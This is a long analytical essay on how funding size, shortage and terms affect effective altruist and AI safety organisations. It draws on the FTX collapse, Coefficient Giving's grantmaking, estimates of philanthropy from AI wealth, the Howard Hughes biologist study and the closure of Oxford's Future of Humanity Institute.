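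Kuhn thought that losing half the money would reduce the results by much more than half. People who care only about money and power tend to be better at getting them than people who are also trying to improve the world. They prefer colleagues who won't expose them, and they have a reason to obstruct the flow of information. Honest people find this unpleasant and leave. Kuhn concluded that, without countermeasures, the proportion of such people would drift towards 100%. This is Zvi's maze theory applied to a whole movement, and the size of the effect is just as uncertain. Kuhn's evidence was second-hand remarks and one grant recipient who admitted having a weak case by the donor's standards.

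A reply to MacAskill's post described a milder version. Its writer predicted that within five years, many of the movement's leaders could each face someone working full time to extract money, influence or status from them. The writer had asked academics in competitive fields how much of their lunchtime talk was about impressing committees and making useful contacts. Their answers ranged from a quarter to three quarters. Researchers who put that much effort into courting funders have less left for research, however sincere they are.

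Hawking thought that student groups' recruiting methods also selected the wrong people by driving off sceptics. Suppose Alice disputes the assumptions of an introductory session, while Bob has been hoping someone will tell him what to do with his life. Organisers whose success depends on the number of committed new members will spend their time on Bob. Fast growth strengthens this effect. If a movement doubles every year, half its members have belonged for less than a year, and they will recruit most of the next intake. James, who worked on a student project called the Global Challenges Project, doubted that organisers were pursuing numbers very hard. In James's experience, most student groups were too small and chaotic to optimise well for anything.

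Low pay also affects who joins. One person who hired for the movement said that candidates objected to high pay far less often than they asked why, if the work was so important, the salary was not well above market rates. Frugality can exclude people with children or without family money. Scarcity also leads to gaming, because an employer that takes only the very best interview performers may end up hiring those who found the questions in advance. A reader who disagreed with the blogger Klee argued that a funder should try to do the most good in total, which may mean tolerating some waste, but accepted that too many selfish recruits would do further harm.

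The Future Fund's open call gives some evidence about who responds to generous funding. Its staff had hoped to attract people from outside the movement, such as technology founders. More than 1,700 people and groups applied in three weeks, but most of the applications that interested the staff came from people already working on these problems or in the movement. The staff funded 4% of applications, which does not suggest that anyone could get money just by saying the right things. Regranting did bring in newcomers, with less vetting. Counting how many of them stayed in the field after their grants ended would help test their motives.

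### Saying what donors want to hear

Deference to donors can affect even people who joined for good reasons. Rosenfeld asked readers to imagine a first-year student who reads a free book about effective altruism and learns that starting a group devoted to longtermism would get them a salary and free trips to conferences. Longtermism is the view that improving the distant future is a key moral priority, and the student has little reason to look for flaws in the argument for it. Rosenfeld had met several organisers who weren't convinced of longtermism but chose it for the money. Longtermism was the best-funded part of the movement and the part where mistakes would take longest to show.

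One commenter on *The funding conversation we left unfinished*, who had spoken with Bankman-Fried, was reluctant to insult him even after FTX's collapse, in case he became powerful again. The commenter said this sometimes led to too much caution and sometimes, in reaction, to recklessness.

A team that defers to its donor may publish as many papers as ever, but its results suffer because it works on a less valuable problem, or because nobody tells the donor that a favourite project is failing. Over time this can become mission drift, in which an organisation gradually moves away from its stated purpose. Counting papers won't reveal this, so an observer would have to check whether a team's topics change soon after its donor's interests do, and whether its staff say the same things in anonymous surveys as they do in public. Even if the topics do follow the donor's interests, the team and donor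 may both be responding to the same new evidence.

Funders knew about the danger. The Future Fund used regrantors partly to compensate for its own blind spots, and one regrant funded $100,000 in prizes for criticism of effective altruism. MacAskill pointed out that three to five of the ten most popular posts on the movement's forum were critical of it or at least self-critical. But it is easier for grantees to criticise the movement in general than to criticise the person who will decide on their next grant.

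### The cost of not spending

MacAskill agreed that careless spending could damage the movement, but thought it was more likely to fail by doing too little. People criticise organisations that waste money but rarely notice when a useful organisation is never founded. He estimated that the fortunes behind the movement could support about $2 billion of giving a year without shrinking, and thought finding good ways to spend sums of that size mattered more than saving money on lunch.

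Two of MacAskill's calculations show why generous funding might be worthwhile. In one, a student retreat costs $200 per person. The expected donations exceed that cost if the retreat has more than a 1 in 500,000 chance of leading a given attendee to earn and donate $100 million. In the other, a funder spends $10 million on 100 grants of $100,000, and 99 achieve nothing. The last one reveals a project that can absorb $100 million and do 20% more good per dollar than the funder's next best option, a gain equivalent to $20 million.

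The second calculation works only if the $100 million is still there when the experiment ends. MacAskill also argued that the movement had raised more than $30 billion for about $200 million spent, but most of that was Bankman-Fried's estimated $24 billion fortune. He said the total could fall sharply if FTX crashed, but treated the growth in funding as more than a fluke. His role at the Future Fund is another reason for caution, though he wrote the post in a personal capacity.

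Although the fortune is gone, it is still true that a team that tries only safe projects learns little about riskier ones. Rosenfeld and Kuhn warned most clearly about the effects of the extra money, but both thought it was probably good on balance, and neither was asking anyone to turn it down.

### What the collapse did

FTX went bankrupt on 11 November 2022. The fund's five staff members resigned. In *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned*, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues could only offer to answer grantees' questions in a personal capacity. According to *Sadly, FTX*, money that the fund had promised but not yet paid out would not be coming.

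Grantees could also lose money they had already received. The FTX companies had made over 1,200 charitable donations, and the lawyers handling the bankruptcy recovered about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits without going to court, according to *FTX Examiner Report*. They started with the largest donations, but people who had received less than $50,000 also got letters asking for the money back. Effective Ventures, the legal home of several effective altruist organisations, repaid all $26,786,503 it had received from FTX in 2022, under a settlement quoted in *habryka's Quick takes*.

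One person in AI safety later recalled that many people who had been donating part of their salaries had left their jobs to start new organisations. When the FTX money disappeared, the field had about as much funding as before but many more people competing for it. This person guessed that hundreds might have made career decisions they would not have made without FTX.

The whole movement shrank in the following months. *How has FTX's collapse impacted EA?* (2023) gathered public figures on participation, nearly a year after the bankruptcy:

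- New pledges to give away a share of income had fallen by about 70%.
- The movement's newsletter had been gaining about 290 subscribers a month and was now losing about 150.
- Donations through EA Funds, which pools gifts from many donors, were 23% lower in the first nine months of 2023 than in the same months of 2022.
- In a survey in December 2022, 30% of respondents had substantially lost trust in the movement's public figures or leaders.

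The collapse is a poor test of whether people had come for the money. Such people should have left when it ran out, but the fraud gave sincere members a reason to leave too, and the figures can't separate the two groups. The fall in donations to EA Funds doesn't settle the question either, because donors were giving money rather than receiving it, so loss of trust seems a likelier explanation than loss of grants.

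### The argument returns

According to *The funding conversation we left unfinished*, the crash ended the discussion about funding just as it was starting. The author expected new donations from dozens or perhaps a few hundred software engineers, who could each give between several hundred thousand and a few million dollars a year. The author welcomed more money for effective charities but worried about who would join the community and who would leave.

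A commenter was more worried about conflicts of interest. Some of the new donors would still work at leading AI companies or hold much of their wealth in AI shares, which would give them a financial reason to dislike campaigns to stop or pause the development of advanced AI. People might quietly stop writing in favour of a pause. A grantmaker who advises several donors might stop recommending pause campaigns to any of them, because a donor with AI shares could object that their gifts were freeing up other people's money for the campaigns. Even if nobody changed their views, outsiders could portray the funded groups as a lobbying arm for Anthropic's shareholders.

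The commenter suggested that groups disclose and limit the share of their budgets that comes from such donors. Groups working on especially sensitive questions might refuse large gifts from them, or get longer-term funding with some protection against non-renewal. Other donors could pay for work that might upset AI companies.

In 2026 another critic made a stronger prediction, that money from Anthropic's staff would pay for many technical researchers and crowd out activists who want to shut down AI companies' work. That critic also thinks alignment may be unsolvable, so part of the disagreement is about which work is useful, and a growing share of technical research would not by itself prove that donors had distorted the field. The evidence would be stronger if groups stopped discussing a pause after taking money from AI shareholders while similar groups without such money continued.

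Another commenter doubted that these worries were worth the effort and called such discussions "too clever by half". The commenter argued that Anthropic might never go public, and that its wealthy staff might give directly to charities they chose themselves. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna had kept control of their giving, as had the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, and the commenter considered Bankman-Fried's impulsive style unusual. If a lot of money did arrive, people could adapt then. The commenter gave about a 10% chance that the conversation was worth having so early, called the numbers behind that estimate arbitrary, and offered a $10 bet.

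Part of that case has since failed, because Anthropic listed in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, far above the $200 billion named in the bet. Whether its staff will give much to the movement's own funds is still unknown. The commenter may have been right that worrying in advance does little to make people less corruptible. *Maybe this will sound impolite, but are we now in the vulture-feeding business?*, a later post, suggested that publicising the coming billions might attract the very people everyone is worried about.

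### Evidence from older movements and charities

Sociologists have studied these questions in older movements. In *Channeling Black Insurgency* (1986), J. Craig Jenkins and Craig Eckert compared the timing of foundation grants to the US civil rights movement, from the early 1950s to 1980, with that of protests reported in the press. The grants mostly followed the protests, so foundations had not created the movement. Foundations favoured moderate groups and professional organisations with paid staff over the local groups that had carried out much of the protest. Jenkins and Eckert called this channelling, because the money steered the movement towards certain kinds of organisation and tactics.

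This supports the claim that donors influence what a movement does, but not the claim that their money makes it less effective. Protest is only one way to change a society, and professional groups helped enforce rights that protesters had won. The timing is also weak evidence that the grants caused the movement's decline. If foundations respond to a peak in protest, their spending will rise just as protest is about to fall, whether or not the grants have any effect.

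*The Rationalization of Charity* (Hwang and Powell, 2009) studied how charities become more like businesses. Hwang and Powell interviewed leaders of a random sample of 200 charities in the San Francisco Bay Area about their use of strategic plans, independent audits, numerical evaluation of programmes and consultants. Charities with full-time paid managers used these practices more, as did those with foundation funding. The study did not follow charities before and after a grant, so foundations may partly have chosen charities that already worked this way. It also did not measure how many people the charities helped, and a practice such as strategic planning may either waste staff time or help a team decide which projects to drop.

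## Shortage of money does more harm than growth

Many effective altruist organisations are small, but people who worry about a shortage of money doubt that this makes them fast. A team of six that can't afford an accountant, or doesn't know whether it will exist next spring, already loses a lot of time. Some of what critics of growth call bureaucracy would save that time. A project that nobody funds also produces nothing, even if its founders would have worked quickly.

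### The price of staying small

The head of a two-person research organisation made this case in detail after FTX's collapse, but warned that the piece was written quickly and should be read with considerable caution. Most of the movement's money comes from very few funders and goes to many small nonprofits. The writer considers this combination unusual and mostly harmful.

Having many small organisations duplicates overhead, because each has to arrange its own accounts, legal advice, personnel and computer systems. This work often falls to a founder who is neither good at it nor interested in it. One such founder spent months on tasks like choosing accountants and setting up payments. Suppose ten groups of three people each lose half a person's time this way, leaving the equivalent of 25 people for the main work. If the groups merged and two specialists among the 30 did all the administration,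 28 would be left. The gain disappears if the merged organisation also needs three full-time managers. The case for merging therefore depends on how much management growth adds, which is what critics of growth worry about.

Staff are also harder to move between projects. Amazon built the first version of Prime in under two months, largely because Jeff Bezos could quickly put the right people on it. Nobody has that authority over a collection of tiny nonprofits. Someone who wants to try another project for a few months often has to resign and apply for a new job, which can take two to six months or more. Leaders are the hardest to move, because many of them personally hold the relationship with the funder.

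Lightcone's staff drew the opposite lesson from their change of direction, when nearly everyone stopped working on the forum to work on places to meet. Both accounts can be right. Lightcone had a broad purpose and adaptable staff, so the whole team could change direction together. A small nonprofit with a narrow mission statement and a grant tied to it can't do that, and its staff can't easily join another organisation's project. A large organisation may struggle to change direction as a whole but can move five people between teams.

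Small organisations are also hard to close. A large one can end a project and keep its best people, whereas closing a small nonprofit puts everyone out of work, so its leaders get good at finding reasons to carry on. Funders tend to make this worse by politely saying that a project isn't a fit for them and suggesting it try elsewhere, and the group then spends months on more applications. Some groups lose most of their staff but receive just enough money to stay open. On this account, uncertain funding can keep weak projects alive, as critics of abundance say easy money does.

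The writer also argues that small groups still have a form of middle management. Eight groups of five may have no middle managers, but they have eight boards, and a few funders above the boards decide which groups continue. Board members usually treat the role as an unpaid sideline. Team members typically choose them, which is an obvious source of bias, and it is unclear who holds them to account. Someone still has to do the difficult part of a manager's job, getting many people to work towards the same end, but with less time and less knowledge of the work.

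The business argument is weaker. The writer points out that Apple's market value rose from $30 billion in 2005 to $2.7 trillion, while all the companies backed by Y Combinator, a well-known investor in start-ups, had reached a combined $600 billion. But this compares start-ups with a company already known to have succeeded, and market value is a poor proxy for success in research. A commenter added that founders work far harder because the organisation feels like their own. The writer replied that independence is better than joining a mediocre host organisation, but that a flexible host with good resources could be better than independence, and that working in a very small team had been isolating.

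Funders may be unintentionally keeping organisations small. An executive at one of the movement's larger research groups thought that funders liked taking chances on young organisations but were reluctant to give large sums to large ones. The executive thought this was probably sensible, since early success is often partly luck and larger grants should meet a higher standard. But most funders also avoid multi-year commitments, and an organisation with a large payroll can't easily cope with getting $1 million one year and not knowing whether it will get it again. The executive said this complaint didn't apply to Open Philanthropy. Someone familiar with another of its large grantees hadn't noticed much reluctance there either.

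### Charities that can't afford overhead

Ann Goggins Gregory and Don Howard, who worked at the nonprofit consultancy Bridgespan, described a more general problem in 2009 and called it the nonprofit starvation cycle. Donors underestimate what it costs to run a charity, and they favour charities that report low overhead. Charities respond by spending too little on overhead and reporting even less than they spend. The low figures reinforce donors' expectations, so a charity that reports an honest figure looks wasteful. At four youth charities that Bridgespan studied, reported overhead ranged from 13% to 22% of spending, while actual overhead ranged from 17% to 35%.

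A charity caught in this cycle has old computers, untrained staff and no reliable way of knowing what its programmes cost. When it receives a large gift, it hires a finance manager and buys a database, which looks to outsiders just like growing bureaucracy.

Whether hiring an administrator gives a team more research time can depend on the size of the team. Suppose each researcher loses half a day of a five-day week to invoices and visas, and an administrator paid as much as a researcher would take over all of this work. In a team of six, the administrator would free up the equivalent of 0.6 of a full-time researcher, which is less than the same salary would buy. At ten researchers the two are equal, and at twenty the administrator frees up twice as much time as the salary would otherwise buy.

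A shortage of money can even cause the dilution that critics blame on abundant funding. A team without unrestricted funding has to take on whatever work funders will pay for, which scattered the research at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

Effective altruists mostly judge charities by results rather than overhead, so the pressure that Gregory and Howard described should be weaker among them, though it may still exist. The critic of small organisations blamed years of underinvestment in management for many of the movement's problems. In 2026 a coach who works with charity leaders generally, not just effective altruists, complained that funders who pay only for programmes leave charities without the support they need to run them.

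### Grants that wait for someone to read them

In AI safety, some of the shortage of money comes from the funder's lack of staff. Jake Mendel, a grantmaker on Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team, wrote in a recruiting post that the team had tripled its headcount in a year and increased its grants from $40 million in 2024 to over $140 million in 2025 (*three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking*, 2025). The team thought the impact of each dollar had "stayed about the same" for both its best and its weakest grants.

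If that is right, growth did not reduce this team's total output or its output per person. But the figures measure how a funder judges its own grants, not what the grantees produced. Many of the 2025 grants are unlikely to have produced results by the time Mendel wrote. Outsiders may also judge the same grants differently. One critic, who had discussed the matter with Coefficient Giving in three calls, thought it mostly failed to fund work that people with a strong technical grasp of the hardest problems would consider helpful.

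The team also had only three people investigating grants, so tripling probably meant growing from one person to three, and nobody who blames growth expects it to cause trouble at that size.

Mendel's best example is the researcher Jason Gross, who asked for $10,000 to pay for computing. Mendel encouraged a bigger project, and after several conversations gave Gross and Rajashree Agrawal $1 million. They founded Theorem, a company that works on mathematical proofs that software behaves correctly, and later raised money at one of the highest valuations in their Y Combinator group. They say they would probably not have aimed so high without the grant. The valuation suggests that the pair could use a hundred times what Gross first asked for, though it doesn't show that their work has made anyone safer.

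By the following spring, the lack of staff at funders had become a standard complaint. Muehlhauser (2026) estimated in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that each new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. If it hires one fewer, that money usually sits in an account for another year. A former Coefficient Giving grantmaker recalled that proposals plausibly good enough to fund waited too long or were rejected, mostly because nobody had time to evaluate them.

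Not all readers of Muehlhauser's post were convinced. One, who sometimes works as a temporary grantmaker for another funder, named five AI safety organisations that could each use an extra $10 million, and asked why Coefficient Giving didn't fund them. Muehlhauser answered that some groups want other donors to avoid depending on one, and that some are in a queue for renewal. He added that others had found new uses for money soon after their last grant, and that Coefficient Giving's staff can't investigate every such claim every few months. Another reader divided roughly 1,400 people working on AI safety by 50 grantmakers and got 28 each, which seemed a light load. A second Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that 1,400 was probably too low, and that the ratio leaves out much of the work, which is finding founders for organisations that don't exist yet.

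Coefficient Giving has since grown quickly. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million to technical safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, though these figures cover more than Mendel's team. It was on track for over $1 billion in 2026, with $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. It also removed approval steps as it grew. A typical grant now needs active agreement from only one person besides the main investigator, and staff approved an initial $10 million for a mathematics institute twelve days after the first conversation. An organisation can evidently grow and cut bureaucracy at the same time, at least when its leaders set out to. But Coefficient Giving still describes staff time as its main constraint.

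Rob Reich, a political theorist who studies philanthropy at Stanford, said in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, a public discussion held in July 2026, that rich donors want to be highly effective, give everything away in their lifetimes and employ few people, but can usually manage only two of the three. The Gates Foundation meant to stay small and now employs one or two thousand people. Coefficient Giving has about 180, more than its chief executive, Alexander Berger, would have guessed ten years earlier. Reich advises anyone who wants to give away $100 billion quickly to hire staff.

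### How much money, and how fast

Absorptive capacity is the amount of new money an organisation or field can spend before the results per dollar fall sharply. It became a popular subject in May 2026, when Ransohoff (2026), in *The third wave of American philanthropy*, estimated that AI wealth would add between $37 billion and $100 billion a year to intended giving. She called her method napkin math. It starts with three pools of money:

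- $220 billion for the OpenAI Foundation, which is 26% of a company then worth $850 billion.
- $90 billion from Anthropic's founders, who had pledged 80% of a holding that she took to be 13% of a $900 billion company.
- $60 billion from Anthropic's employees, which she considered conservative.

That makes $370 billion. Ransohoff assumed that the donors would want to spend 10% of it a year, since foundations typically pay out 5% to 9% and donor-advised funds 20% to 25%. Her high figure assumes that both companies double in value and that worried donors spend 15%. The assumed rate of spending matters as much as the companies' value:

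| Spent each year | Of $370 billion | Of $740 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | $5.6 billion | $11 billion |
| 5% | $18.5 billion | $37 billion |
| 10% | $37 billion | $74 billion |
| 15% | $55.5 billion | $111 billion |

Anthropic's share sale in November changes the figures but not the overall conclusion. The founders' pledge is now worth about $112 billion, and the staff's pledges and the company's match are together worth perhaps $105 billion. This raises the total to $437 billion, a tenth of which is about $44 billion. If the OpenAI stake is worth only $130 billion, as Olson estimates, the total falls to $347 billion, a tenth of which is about $35 billion.

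Berger thought Ransohoff's numbers were reasonable as orders of magnitude, but said they depend on the value of two volatile companies and that nobody knows how quickly the giving will start. Berger also thought she overstated how new the wave of giving is. Even $40 billion a year would add less than 10% to American charitable giving. It amounts to about five Gates Foundations, which is a lot to build, though one already exists. Berger estimated that the 2025 cuts to US foreign aid were also roughly $40 billion a year, so at worst the new money could fill the gap they left.

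Reich thought the estimate might be far too high or far too low. Even when rich people have made public efforts to give more, they have tended to give only 1% or 1.5% a year. That is probably a share of all their wealth, whereas Ransohoff's 10% applies to money already meant for charity, so the two rates aren't strictly comparable. But pledged money can also go unspent. Donor-advised funds have no minimum payout, and the firms that run them earn fees on whatever stays in. Berger was less worried, because these funds pay out around 20% a year on average. Reich answered that, despite this average, some people leave the money there for a lifetime. The estimate might instead be too low if donors expect AI to end scarcity within ten or twenty years. They would then have a reason to spend much faster, since there may be less for charity to do afterwards.

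Reich also complained that Ransohoff had left out government. American governments spend far more than any donor, and a charity that finds something useful will usually need a government to provide it to everyone.

### Who could spend it

Ransohoff thought American philanthropy, which already handles $600 billion a year, could absorb another $50 billion, but she doubted that there were $50 billion worth of projects that these particular donors would find compelling. That money would pay for 100 organisations the size of GiveWell, or 5,000 the size of the Institute for Progress, a think tank with a budget of about $10 million. She concluded that there were too few great organisations by orders of magnitude.

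The Center for Global Development (CGD), a think tank that works on poverty, replied on 27 July with *We Can Spend $50 Billion a Year Effectively*. It proposes sending much of the money through organisations that are already large, which avoids waiting for new ones to grow. GiveDirectly, which gives cash to poor households, spent about $100 million on its international programmes in 2024 and says it could deliver $1.4 billion within a few years. Gavi, which buys vaccines for poor countries, could use $4 billion to $5 billion by 2030 just to expand malaria vaccination. It would cost about $13 billion to give livestock or cash, plus some coaching, to the extremely poor people whom existing programmes could reach in 18 countries.

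One of CGD's examples goes against the idea that growth makes each dollar achieve less. The International Rescue Committee can currently treat about 600,000 children a year for severe wasting, the most dangerous form of malnutrition. It estimates that with $450 million a year it could treat 10 million children a year within five years, and that the cost per child would fall from $67 to $44. If so, it would treat nearly seventeen times as many children for about eleven times the money.

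These are the charity's own projections, and CGD calls its sample budget for the $50 billion very rough. Several of the largest items are one-off or spread over several years, so they wouldn't use up $50 billion every year. The writers have worked closely with some of the organisations they recommend, and one writer chairs the board of another recommended organisation. A later post in the same series, CGD's *Putting the AI Windfall to Work* (2026), argued for spending the money on partnerships with national health systems instead of separate programmes.

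CGD's case also doesn't carry over easily to AI safety. Its examples are treatments and payments that people already know how to deliver, and each additional child needs much the same care. Research can't be scaled up by buying more of the same thing. It depends on finding people with ideas worth testing, and AI safety's leading funder says that it can't yet find or evaluate them fast enough. Both fields do have trouble choosing what to fund. CGD agrees that too few organisations know how to choose between programmes, and suggests paying research groups with experience of evidence and costs to run large competitions.

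Others were angrier about the talk of missing organisations. One reader of Ransohoff's essay noted that the United States has more than 1.5 million charities, 88% of which operate on less than $500,000 a year. Fifty billion dollars would give $250,000 to 200,000 of them annually, or about one in eight. The reader thought the people who can use the money already exist and are underpaid and exhausted. MacKenzie Scott's large gifts to existing charities were cited as evidence that this can work. Another reader, who had tried to raise money from effective altruists for a different sort of nonprofit, thought most charities don't offer what such donors want, so someone would have to persuade the donors with evidence they trust.

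For most small charities, $250,000 would be at least half a year's budget, so it counts as large funding here. The proposal therefore assumes that sudden money helps small teams, which critics of growth dispute.

In *Silicon Valley Can't See Half the Social Sector*, Jason Lewis (2026), who teaches nonprofit management, objected to both sides' picture of a sector waiting for money. He argued that charities which deliver services tend to lose their independence when they rely on outside funders. They focus on the scale of what they provide and become more alike. Congregations, veterans' posts and neighbourhood associations depend on members who turn up and cover the costs themselves, and a grant can't supply such members. Few AI safety groups depend on members in this way, but some of the movement's local groups do, and shortage of money may not be what limits them.

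### More in total, less per person

A grant can raise a team's total output even if growth lowers output per person, as critics argue. Epoch AI, which tracks the progress of AI, is roughly tripling its capacity with a $68 million grant from Coefficient Giving. If each staff member published half as much as before, Epoch would still produce about 50% more in total.

The arithmetic is less reassuring for work whose results can't simply be added up. Kairos, which brings people into AI safety, received $50 million for two years, doubled in size in six months and plans to double again in the next six. If nobody leaves, half its staff will then have been there for less than six months and three quarters for less than a year. Kairos may well run far more programmes, but that won't help much if scaling too early has committed it to the wrong ones.

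Delaying funding also does harm. Coefficient Giving argues that organisations need time to hire and plan, so money today is worth more to them than money in two years. This argument is most persuasive when a deadline is close and the team already knows what to do. A team still looking for its approach might use the two years to find it, if it has enough money to keep operating.

Coefficient Giving also leaves some funding gaps unfilled on purpose. One reason Muehlhauser gave was that a group may do some good with more money, but less per dollar than Coefficient Giving could achieve elsewhere. The field gains if the funder backs a better project instead. But if the money goes unspent because nobody has time to look for one, even a clumsy expansion might have done more good.

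## The terms of the money matter more than the amount

Two teams of ten can each receive $3 million on different terms. One gets a single gift, spends it on whatever seems most useful, and writes to the donor once a year. The other gets six grants for six named projects, each with its own budget, deadline and report. People who think terms matter most would expect the team with six grants to be slower, although both teams have the same income and number of staff. On this view, critics of growth blame wealth for delays caused by restrictions, reporting, slow decisions and the institutions that hold a team's money.

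Recipients may spend an unrestricted grant as they see fit, while a restricted grant pays only for a named project or budget line. If a restricted project goes badly, the team can't move its staff to a better one without asking permission or losing the money for their salaries. Restricted grants also add paperwork, because someone has to divide shared expenses such as rent and the accountant's time among them. But restrictions protect donors. Someone who gives money for mosquito nets could fairly object if the charity spent it on a podcast, and a firm agreement about purpose can keep a charity from drifting away from its mission.

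The length of a grant matters too, because an early review can discourage researchers from taking on risky work. Suppose a safe line of research will certainly produce 4 units of value over six years. A risky one has an even chance of producing 10 units or nothing, and shows no results before the fourth year. The risky work is worth more on average, at 5 units. But if the funder drops anyone who has nothing to show after three years, the risky work will never produce anything, and a sensible researcher will choose the safe line. A funder with a lenient first review can get the risky work for the same money. In the economist Gustavo Manso's formal model of this argument, a funder who wants people to explore should tolerate early failure, reward long-run success, and give useful feedback along the way.

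### Biologists on long and short grants

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011), in *Incentives and Creativity*, looked for this effect among American biologists. They compared scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private organisation that spends almost $700 million a year on research and science education, with similar scientists who relied on the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder. The two funders' terms differed in several ways:

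| | Howard Hughes | Standard NIH grant |
|---|---|---|
| Length | usually five years, then renewable | three to five years |
| What it pays for | a person | a project |
| First renewal | lenient | as strict as later ones |
| If the funder doesn't renew | two more years of support | the money stops |
| Time to review | six weeks | at least three months |

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute is stricter at its second review of scientists than at its first. About 15% lost their appointments at the first review, and 28% of those who remained lost theirs at the second. Scientists who had published more were no more likely to pass the first review, but they were clearly more likely to pass the second.

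Howard Hughes chooses people who are already outstanding, so comparing them with ordinary biologists would show very little. Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 scientists whom Howard Hughes appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 scientists in the same fields who had won prestigious early-career prizes. They estimated each person's chance of a Howard Hughes appointment from earlier papers, federal funding, sex, degree and type of laboratory, then gave more weight to prize winners who resembled the appointees. Each prize winner's weight is proportional to p/(1−p), where p is the estimated chance, so someone with a 50% chance counts nine times as much as someone with a 10% chance.

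They dropped four Howard Hughes scientists whose records were too good for anyone to match, and 45 prize winners who had almost no chance of an appointment. That left 69 and 348. Their preferred method compares how much each group's output changed after the appointments, rather than how much each group produced, so lasting differences in talent should cancel out. It gave these estimates of the effect of an appointment:

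- 39% more papers in total.
- 55% more papers among the most cited 5% in the life sciences.
- 97% more papers among the most cited 1%.

The Howard Hughes scientists had more failures as well as more successes. Compared with the prize winners, they published 35% to 49% more papers that beat their own previous best, depending on the method, and 31% to 41% more that did worse than their previous worst. If Howard Hughes had merely picked rising stars, one would expect more successes but not more failures. The scientists also moved to newer topics, and their later papers shared about 10% fewer subject keywords with their earlier ones. For three years after the appointments, the two groups published at about the same rate. The Howard Hughes scientists pulled ahead only after four or five years, so a funder who checked after two would have seen no benefit.

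The size of the effect is uncertain. The standard error on the 97% figure implies a range of roughly 23% to 215%. A simpler before-and-after comparison gives an increase of 44%, and a comparison that ignores how the Howard Hughes Medical Institute chose its scientists gives 162%. The appointments weren't random, and Azoulay and colleagues had no data on the candidates who narrowly missed out, so the selection panels may have picked people who were about to try something new anyway.

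A bigger problem for the claim that terms matter more than the amount is that the Howard Hughes scientists also had more money, so the study can't separate the effect of long, flexible terms from that of a larger budget. They published no more papers per dollar than the scientists on federal grants, though that is a crude measure if good ideas are scarce, since a funder may have to pay much more for a few extra breakthroughs. Some of the improvement may also have come from better recruits. The Howard Hughes laboratories each trained 1.1 future prize winners on average, compared with 0.2 in the other laboratories, perhaps because adventurous students prefer to work where the money is secure.

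Project grants also leave more freedom than their terms suggest. In 1980 the NIH funded a three-project proposal by the geneticist Mario Capecchi but strongly advised him to drop the third project. He put almost all his effort into that one, and in 2007 shared a Nobel Prize for the resulting method of altering genes in mice. But Capecchi recalled that the funding would have ended abruptly if the project had failed, and most researchers are probably more obedient.

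The programme would also be hard to copy. Its reviewers are eminent scientists who spend a lot of time giving detailed advice, and Azoulay and colleagues doubted that they could keep doing this if the programme expanded drastically. A public funder also has to spread its money across many institutions and defend its choices to politicians, which is easier when it funds projects rather than people.

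### A productive institute that lacked free money

The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University worked under bad terms while it was poor and under much better ones after it became rich. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005 with three years' money from the entrepreneur James Martin. It studied big questions about humanity's future, including human enhancement, the risk of extinction and, later, AI. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024) is a history by a researcher who worked there from January 2006 until it closed, and who says the account will not be unbiased.

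In its early years the institute had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom. Between November 2005 and July 2007 it produced 40 journal papers, 43 other articles and book chapters, and five books. If these four wrote all the journal papers, they averaged nearly six each per year, though unpaid associates may have helped.

Staff felt they had to write papers that other academics would recognise and take on less relevant topics for the money. One member complained that without unrestricted funds they had to "chase academic funding pots", and that private donors might then hold the less relevant work against them. A project on human enhancement for the European Union took up much of the institute's first few years. Later the reinsurance company Amlin gave £0.9 million, about a fifth of the institute's funding up to 2016, for research on whether insurers' shared computer models could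 cause a financial crisis. Sandberg considers this research useful but not a natural fit.

The number of papers is therefore a poor measure of how well the institute was doing. Restricted money may even have increased the number of papers, because academic funders want them. Sandberg places the institute's high point much later, just before the pandemic, when it had far more staff and could choose its own subjects.

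The institute's income rose after Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, about the dangers of very capable AI, became a bestseller in 2014. Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, gave it £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The 2018 grant was about three times what the institute had raised before 2016 from Martin's programmes at Oxford, Amlin and private donors. The institute grew to around 40 staff, plus interns, summer fellows and visitors. Researchers could set up their own groups, and did so on biological risks, population ethics and other subjects. A new programme gave young researchers two years to explore the field.

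But the Future of Humanity Institute never spent a large part of the £13.3 million. The institute belonged to Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which had too few administrators to process the hiring and in 2020 stopped the institute from hiring or raising money. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024, according to its closing statement.

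Its staff collected examples of delay. After both the funder and the university had approved one small grant, it took 308 emails to get the money into the institute's account, and an administrator proposed "the Oxford" as a unit for that amount of work. Jan Kulveit, who had led a project to forecast the first wave of COVID-19, wanted to extend it to the whole world and warn of a possible second wave. A philanthropic funder offered the money, but the university would have found it too difficult to accept, partly because Kulveit meant to hire outside software engineers. Tom Ough reports in *The Anti-Catastrophe League* that Kulveit concluded universities process grants too slowly for a crisis.

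The institute's own contracts made the freeze worse. It generally hired people for two or three years and extended about 30% of the contracts. These short terms let it take chances on unusual candidates, whom Oxford's rules would otherwise have made almost impossible to dismiss. But people left all the time, and the freeze prevented the institute from replacing them. By June 2022 it had only as many staff as in 2017, according to Ough's magazine history, *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*.

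### Why Oxford closed it

Former staff mostly blame Oxford. Everyone from the institute whom Ough interviewed believed the faculty had meant the freezes to stifle their work. The institute's largest team, which studied how to govern AI, left the university in 2021 to escape the faculty's restrictions, and Sandberg says it has been very successful as an independent organisation. Its people and subject were much the same before and after the move, so its success is some evidence that the university had been holding it back. But the team was already doing well, and no similar team stayed behind for comparison.

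Oxford was bureaucratic in 2006 too, so its rules alone don't explain why relations broke down around 2020. Bostrom says the faculty was adding new limits and procedures by then, and several staff said relations had worsened after a new faculty chair arrived in 2018. The university has said little beyond telling the Oxford Times that it regularly considers the best structures for research and had decided to close the institute "after such consideration". The chair declined to comment to Ough. Nearly all the detail therefore comes from the institute's side.

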